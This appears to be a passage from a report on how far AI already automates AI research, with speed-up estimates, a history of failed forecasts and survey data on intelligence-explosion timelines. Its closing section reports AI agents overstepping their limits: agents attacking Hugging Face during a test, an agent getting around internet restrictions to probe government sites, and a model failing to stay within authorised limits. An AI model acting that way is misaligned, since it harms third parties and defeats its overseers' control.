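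Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on what counts as close direction, so reasonable people might classify the same project differently. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of relying on AI to evaluate AI's work. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but measurement errors alone probably don't explain an increase from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

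OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed at these longer tasks. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents also did very little high-level planning.

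By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one day. This measures how long agents ran, not how much they achieved. A researcher who runs four agents for eight hours each on the same problem and keeps only one answer has used four agent-workdays for one result. OpenAI says the overall pace of its progress probably won't rise as fast as measures like these.

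Anthropic has also tested Claude on separate parts of AI research. In one test, Claude rewrites a program that trains a small AI model so that the program runs as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI does best when the goal is fixed and the score is immediate, as they are here, and Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in a real training run.

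Another project left much more of the work to the agents, who studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The poor transfer is a serious problem for Good's loop, because an improvement that works only on small models doesn't produce a better successor.

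Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for AI than carrying it out. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which was told how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But in a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the researcher would still make the better choice more often than not.

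### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks also applies to research that is only partly automated. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days, which is only a fivefold speed-up. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for different shares of the original working time.

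| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The share in the table is a share of time, so the 80 percent of merged code that Claude writes doesn't belong in it, because engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. The 26 percent of research that Claude leads is a closer match, if that work used to take roughly 26 percent of people's time. If it now took no time at all and everything else went at the old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise.

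Anthropic has already run into the kind of bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes. Its engineers can produce code faster than their colleagues can check it, so human review now slows the work. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Automated review helps somewhat. Anthropic found that a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot website.

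### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate by how much. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps only with coding.

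Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of code and other work. If that were true and half of a researcher's time went to code, neither their output nor the amount of code could more than double. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that researchers must be using more code for each unit of other work, perhaps by running extra experiments or writing tools they once did without. The value of the additional code depends on how well code can substitute for other work. Kwa measures this with the elasticity of substitution σ, which this report used earlier to describe whether researchers could replace computing power.

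| Code and other work are | Coding speed per hour | Time spent on code | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| In between (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easy to substitute (σ = 3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The result hardly depends on σ because two effects almost cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from it, so only an enormous gain in coding speed could explain an eightfold increase. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on code, and a much smaller gain is enough.

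The estimate is much more sensitive to what kind of code the researchers write. AI probably helps more with unimportant code than with code where a mistake would be serious. Allowing for this lowers the range to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an early 2025 METR experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each task. A factor of 1.83, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, would bring the gain down to about 2.

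Some of the additional code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Anthropic gives a more impressive example from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 corrections that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done. If a job is worth only two weeks of an engineer's time, having AI do it gains two weeks, even if a person would have needed four years.

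Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for the effect of coding agents, though he says some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic's own staff give a higher figure. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 of its researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and there is good reason to distrust such answers, because people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In the METR experiment, the programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have, and the systems they used were much weaker, so AI probably does help now.

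### Estimates of the speed-up caused by AI

When researchers become more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a 2.83-fold rise in productivity would raise the pace 1.77-fold, and a 2.5-fold rise, Kwa's central estimate, would raise it about 1.66-fold. Doubling the pace would take about a 3.5-fold rise in productivity.

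This helps explain why Anthropic can describe large gains for its staff and a modest gain in progress. One threshold in its safety policy is met if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. In April 2026, Anthropic described the effect of Mythos Preview as "well short of" this. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

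Anthropic has not published the method behind the April judgement, so outsiders can't check it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier judgement, in the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support it. METR thought that the staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the level of risk, and that the argument overlooked the chance that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic has reasons to err in either direction, since a high figure impresses investors and a low one keeps the company below its own threshold.

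Evidence of a larger effect appeared in late 2026, after METR studied Anthropic's internal progress. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the study's main findings in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* AI progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic acknowledged at about the same time that its pace of progress might be twice that of 2024 and 2025.

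If the pace really doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. That is close to the 1.77 that follows from Kwa's simplest model, but the doubling and the 80 percent come from different organisations and may not refer to the same acceleration. METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. On that version, scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. A single model that far ahead could be due to chance. Even with training compute ruled out, there are other possible causes, such as more chips for experiments. OpenAI notes that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since January 2025, but that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

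The definition of recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself* requires full automation. By that definition, Woodhouse is wrong to conclude from the doubling that Anthropic has largely met its own standard. A doubled pace also need not keep increasing, because a constant twofold speed-up only makes the exponential curve steeper. Good's loop sustains itself only if the gains from each new model outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

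Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues had found a shortfall of less than a factor of two, but they used a generous figure for the productivity of Anthropic's engineers. Naam argues that OpenAI's agents still automate only short stretches of research and that further progress will need exponentially more chips and money. In September, he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of it costs more than the last. According to Noahpinion, their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

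The price of computing offers an indirect check. If better algorithms let each chip do much more useful work, companies should be willing to pay more for chips, at least until supply catches up. Todd thought prices might be rising in this way, but judged that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. Higher prices are also ambiguous evidence, since ordinary growth in the number of customers would raise them too.

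The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the slow start is misleading. Noahpinion quotes his comparison with mathematics, where AI went from making mistakes in four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He thinks great persistence will uncover many easy gains that people have missed in AI research too. The speed test, in which Claude went from a threefold to a 52-fold improvement within a year, supports his view. But unlike a proof, a new training method has to be confirmed with a large training run, and AI has not yet made those cheap. The method may fail on a full-sized model, as happened in Anthropic's own project.

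## How predicted dates have fared and what forecasters say now

By December 2026, most of the best-known dates predicted for superhuman machines had passed without such machines appearing. The table includes two dates for machines that think like people, from the roboticist Moravec's *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). It also includes one date from Turing, cited in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), and two from the heads of AI companies, reported in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

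| Author | Made | Event | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A program passes for human in 30% of typed conversations | 2000 | Failed, though later programs did it |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Too vague to score |
| Von Foerster | 1960 | Infinite population | 13 November 2026 | Failed |
| Good | 1962 | The baby Newton and an explosion in science | 1978 | Failed |
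| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By 2000 | Failed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Failed |
| Moravec | 1978 | Human-equivalent machines for a year's salary | 1998 | Failed |
| Moravec | 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | By 2023 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | The same, as a range | 2005–2030 | Pending |
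| Kurzweil | 2001 | 20,000 years of progress in one century | 2100 | Too vague to score |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | $1,000 buys 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second | About 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Pending |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | People expand their intelligence a billionfold | 2045 | Pending, and hard to score |
| Musk | 2024 | AI more intelligent than any one person | End of 2025 | Failed |
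| Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Pending |

The predicted event has not happened, so this list of dates can't include a success. The dates that have passed were wrong, but later ones might still be right. In 1965, Good claimed only that the machine was more likely than not, so one miss doesn't refute his claim. Predictions about intermediate steps are a fairer test.

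On that test, Moravec did well with hardware. He estimated that a brain does as much computing as a million PDP-10s, the computers AI researchers then used, or a trillion steps a second. He expected a ten-million-dollar computer to reach that speed by the start of the new century. In 2000 the world's fastest computer, IBM's ASCI White, could do about 12 trillion calculations a second and cost about $110 million, or $9 million per trillion. By 2010 a graphics card for a few hundred dollars could do a trillion, but nobody had a program that made one think like a person.

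Moravec got the year 2010 from an analogy with evolution. He estimated that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he expected semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so another thirty years led to 2010. He chose the stages himself and gave no reason why engineering should advance in the same proportions as evolution.

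More recent forecasters have often predicted dates that were too late. The 352 researchers who answered the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and language models were doing so by 2023. In a larger survey in October 2023, Korzekwa and colleagues found that researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. Agents were already training models in Anthropic's experiments in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

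Forecasters before 2000 therefore predicted human-level AI far too early, while those of the past decade have often predicted progress on particular tasks too late. Adding twenty years to every new forecast to correct for the older errors would have made many of the recent ones less accurate.

### Whether AI is always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala wrote the best-known study of predicted dates for AI. They used 257 predictions two researchers had collected from literature published since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year the author gave even odds. If an author had dated only superintelligence or a partial form of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged, so the data mix different events.

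Armstrong and Sotala found what they called weak evidence that people prefer to predict human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, in line with the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34 percent) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). The three single years that Good named were also in the range, at 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the idea that people predict AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

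Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing, because experts and non-experts chose such similar dates. The 15 predictions that had already failed also looked much like the rest, but this comparison is weaker than it seems because only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed by 2012.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts at all. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each author had arrived at a date. "Expert authority" in that column meant that the author had relied on an expert's intuition, without a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and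 Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. The differences do not show who is right. People who think general AI is near have more reason to work on it, so the first group's optimism may have led them into the field rather than come from what they learned there.

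People who publish a date may also differ from those who don't. The data set counted Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists as one prediction. Most respondents seem to have correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

The study's more general argument still holds despite the error. Experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting when the first human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also argue that people can schedule progress fairly well when it needs only a lot of ordinary work, but that progress is harder to predict when it needs a new insight. Mathematicians, for example, rarely say when someone will solve a famous problem. In a later paper on five famous predictions, Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that experts are generally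 overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement, according to his summary, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

### Current forecasts

The largest source of dates predicted by experts is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The answers therefore predate nearly all of the automation of AI research that Anthropic and OpenAI have described.

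The Forecasting Research Institute published newer dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well on earlier forecasting questions. Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, where about 1,800 or 1,900 people had answered each of its two questions about general AI by July 2026.

| Forecasters | Event | Answers from | Even odds by |
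|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
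| Superforecasters | The same | 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | A "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI | July 2026 | October 2032 |

The 2050 date assumes that AI of this kind will exist before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80 percent. Their answers therefore imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80), reaching even odds some years later. The question also asked when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which could be later than its arrival.

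Forecasts of what a panel will say are easy to mistake for forecasts of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that events most resembled its "rapid" scenario, and it corrected the wording after a reader objected. An expert could expect 23 percent of the panel to give that answer and still be certain that those panelists would be wrong.

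Metaculus uses lists of tests instead of a general standard. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on an American school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, assemble a model car from its instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. A system could pass all these tests without being able to design a better AI system, so neither date is a forecast of when Good's machine will arrive.

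The writer Scott Alexander defines general AI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance that it will exist at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He gives an even chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to. Even if general AI arrives in 2034, a jump in economic growth might therefore not appear until the 2040s.

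The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, in March 2027 a company builds a system that can do all the work of the best programmers, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The project's members considered 2027 the most likely year but did not think the event was more likely than not by then. If someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and spreads the other 80 percent thinly over the next few decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50 percent until much later.

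Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer survey, taken after the events of the summer, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. General AI already existed according to 22 percent, while another 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five years. This puts the median answer around 2029. The survey's definition requires a system to match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than matching people at every task. The sample was also small, and about half of it thought that general AI needed a fundamental discovery. The percentages imply that at least 18 percent of respondents thought both that general AI needs such a discovery and that it already exists or will arrive within five years.

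### How the wording moves the date

In each of its surveys, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

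| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations was 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap cannot come from asking different kinds of people. Perhaps people think of surgeons, judges and other hard cases when asked about occupations, whereas "every task" sounds abstract. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. The date for occupations also moved 66 years closer between 2022 and 2024, so most respondents cannot have had a settled view of it.

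The dates for tasks moved more steadily. In 2016, researchers expected to wait 45 years, and in 2024 they expected to wait 18. Only eight years had passed in between, so the forecast really did become earlier. (AI Impacts originally reported 2060, not 2059, for the survey of 2022.)

Even careful reviewers can mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the 69-year gap, but describes the earlier event as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That much lower standard comes from an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), in which researchers gave even odds of reaching it by some time between 2040 and 2050. Respondents to the newest survey gave a similar date, 2042, but for a much more capable machine.

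The survey's date also depends on how the researchers combine answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose one person gives a 50 percent chance by 2030 and 90 percent by 2045, while another gives 10 percent by 2045 and 50 percent by 2100. Their average reaches 50 percent in 2045, so that would be the survey's date, although the midpoint between their individual 50 percent dates is 2065.

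The people who answer are not typical of the field either. AI Impacts wrote to authors at leading conferences, and 21 percent replied in 2016, 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that optimists may be more likely to take part. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. These staff know the most about how much AI speeds up their own research.

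### What researchers think of the explosion itself

A date for human-level AI does not show whether an explosion would follow. AI Impacts asked respondents how likely it was that an argument for an explosion was broadly correct. In that argument, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

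| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

In both years, 29 percent thought the argument was clearly more likely right than wrong, and about half thought the opposite. Over the same period, researchers' predicted date for machines that can do every task moved 14 years earlier, but they did not become more convinced of Good's loop. Only 299 people answered this question in 2023, but the figures are close enough to rule out a large change of opinion. Both surveys took place before AI did much AI research, so opinion may have changed since.

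Another group estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, assuming that machines could already do every task. The median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. Most researchers apparently believe that human-level AI will transform technology, but probably more slowly than in the fast explosion Yudkowsky expects.

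Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median 10 percent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of human-level AI, and a 60 percent chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's respondents likewise expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI. But the AI Impacts question also counts machines that are only vastly cheaper than people. A machine with the ability of an ordinary accountant at a thousandth of the cost would be better in this sense, but Good would not have called it ultraintelligent.

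In the Cybernews survey, about 26 percent of respondents thought AI could already improve itself repeatedly with reduced human involvement, 21 percent expected this within two years, and 35 percent in three to 25 years. "Reduced" is a weak condition that a company might meet once its agents wrote most of its code. People who apply Anthropic's stricter standard of full automation would presumably give later dates.

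### Why the dates are decades apart

Much of the disagreement is about whether recent trends are a better guide than the long record of failed predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Seven doublings from 16 hours in March 2026 would bring it to about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, by July 2028 at four months per doubling, or by April 2030 at the older rate of seven months. The time horizon for 80 percent success is shorter and would reach the same length nine months later at the faster rate and sixteen months later at the slower one.

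This calculation assumes that the trend will hold for tasks much longer than any METR has measured reliably, and that a system that can do a year's work on a test can also do it in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that particular abilities can appear suddenly even while overall performance improves smoothly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The trend could therefore stay smooth for years without showing when AI will acquire an ability that AI research depends on.

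A forecaster might instead start from the historical record, in which researchers have tried and failed to build human-level AI for 70 years, since 1956. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance of success in the next year after 70 straight failures is 1 in 72, and the chance of success by 2097, 71 years from now, is 50%. But the rule counts each year as one attempt, although researchers have done most of the computing in the history of AI within the past few years. If each unit of computing power counted as an attempt instead, the chance would reach 50% as soon as the total doubled, perhaps within a year or so. Neither answer is credible on its own, and they differ so widely that forecasters can learn little from the record of failure alone.

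Forecasters also disagree about feedback. In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They include the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Antipov reports that they define an intelligence explosion as a sharp acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Based on preliminary evidence, they think a software-driven explosion is possible, and that a single developer could then command the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

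The paper does not set a date for the explosion. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that the paper cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could do research projects lasting months. That ability would meet an important condition for Good's loop, but the loop would still need returns high enough to sustain it. The support of leading figures at two AI companies is evidence that insiders take the idea seriously, but it is weaker evidence about timing, because both companies benefit if people believe their technology is powerful.

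Alexander considers feedback one of the largest gaps in his forecast. He does not know what happens when there is far more AI talent than computing power to test its ideas. Progress might fizzle out or "go vertical", and he says even the AI Futures Project has little confidence in its models of this.

Assuming limits on AI progress leads to later dates. Alexander mentions a possible shortage of computing power around 2028 and the difficulty of training AI to surpass the best people, who have left less data to learn from than average people have. Existing systems may also be unable to learn on the job as a new employee does. A forecaster who thinks solving one of these problems will take a fundamental discovery has little reason to extend METR's curve to 2028, however regular it has been.

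### What the pauses of 2026 do to the dates

Some of these forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as they can. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible and to assume that science continued without major disruption. For individual tasks, it asked when a leading laboratory could succeed within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether it would. These dates might therefore still be correct if every company stopped work for five years and nobody had built the machines.

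In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to pause some of their training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

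Pausing all training for two weeks would delay a trend by two weeks at most, and perhaps by less, since researchers can keep planning experiments in the meantime. That is negligible compared with the decades between forecasts. If competitors are only a few months behind, even a much longer pause at one company would mainly change who gets there first.

OpenAI's pause in September was potentially more important. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. AI systems need tools to write and test code, so the pause interrupted those models' role in speeding up AI research. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause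 had no fixed length. A forecaster who expects strong feedback should expect a larger delay from such a pause than one who thinks AI contributes little to research.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company can still use a shelved model for its own research. But Metaculus counts a general AI only once somebody has announced it publicly, so a company could have a system that meets the definition months before the question resolves.
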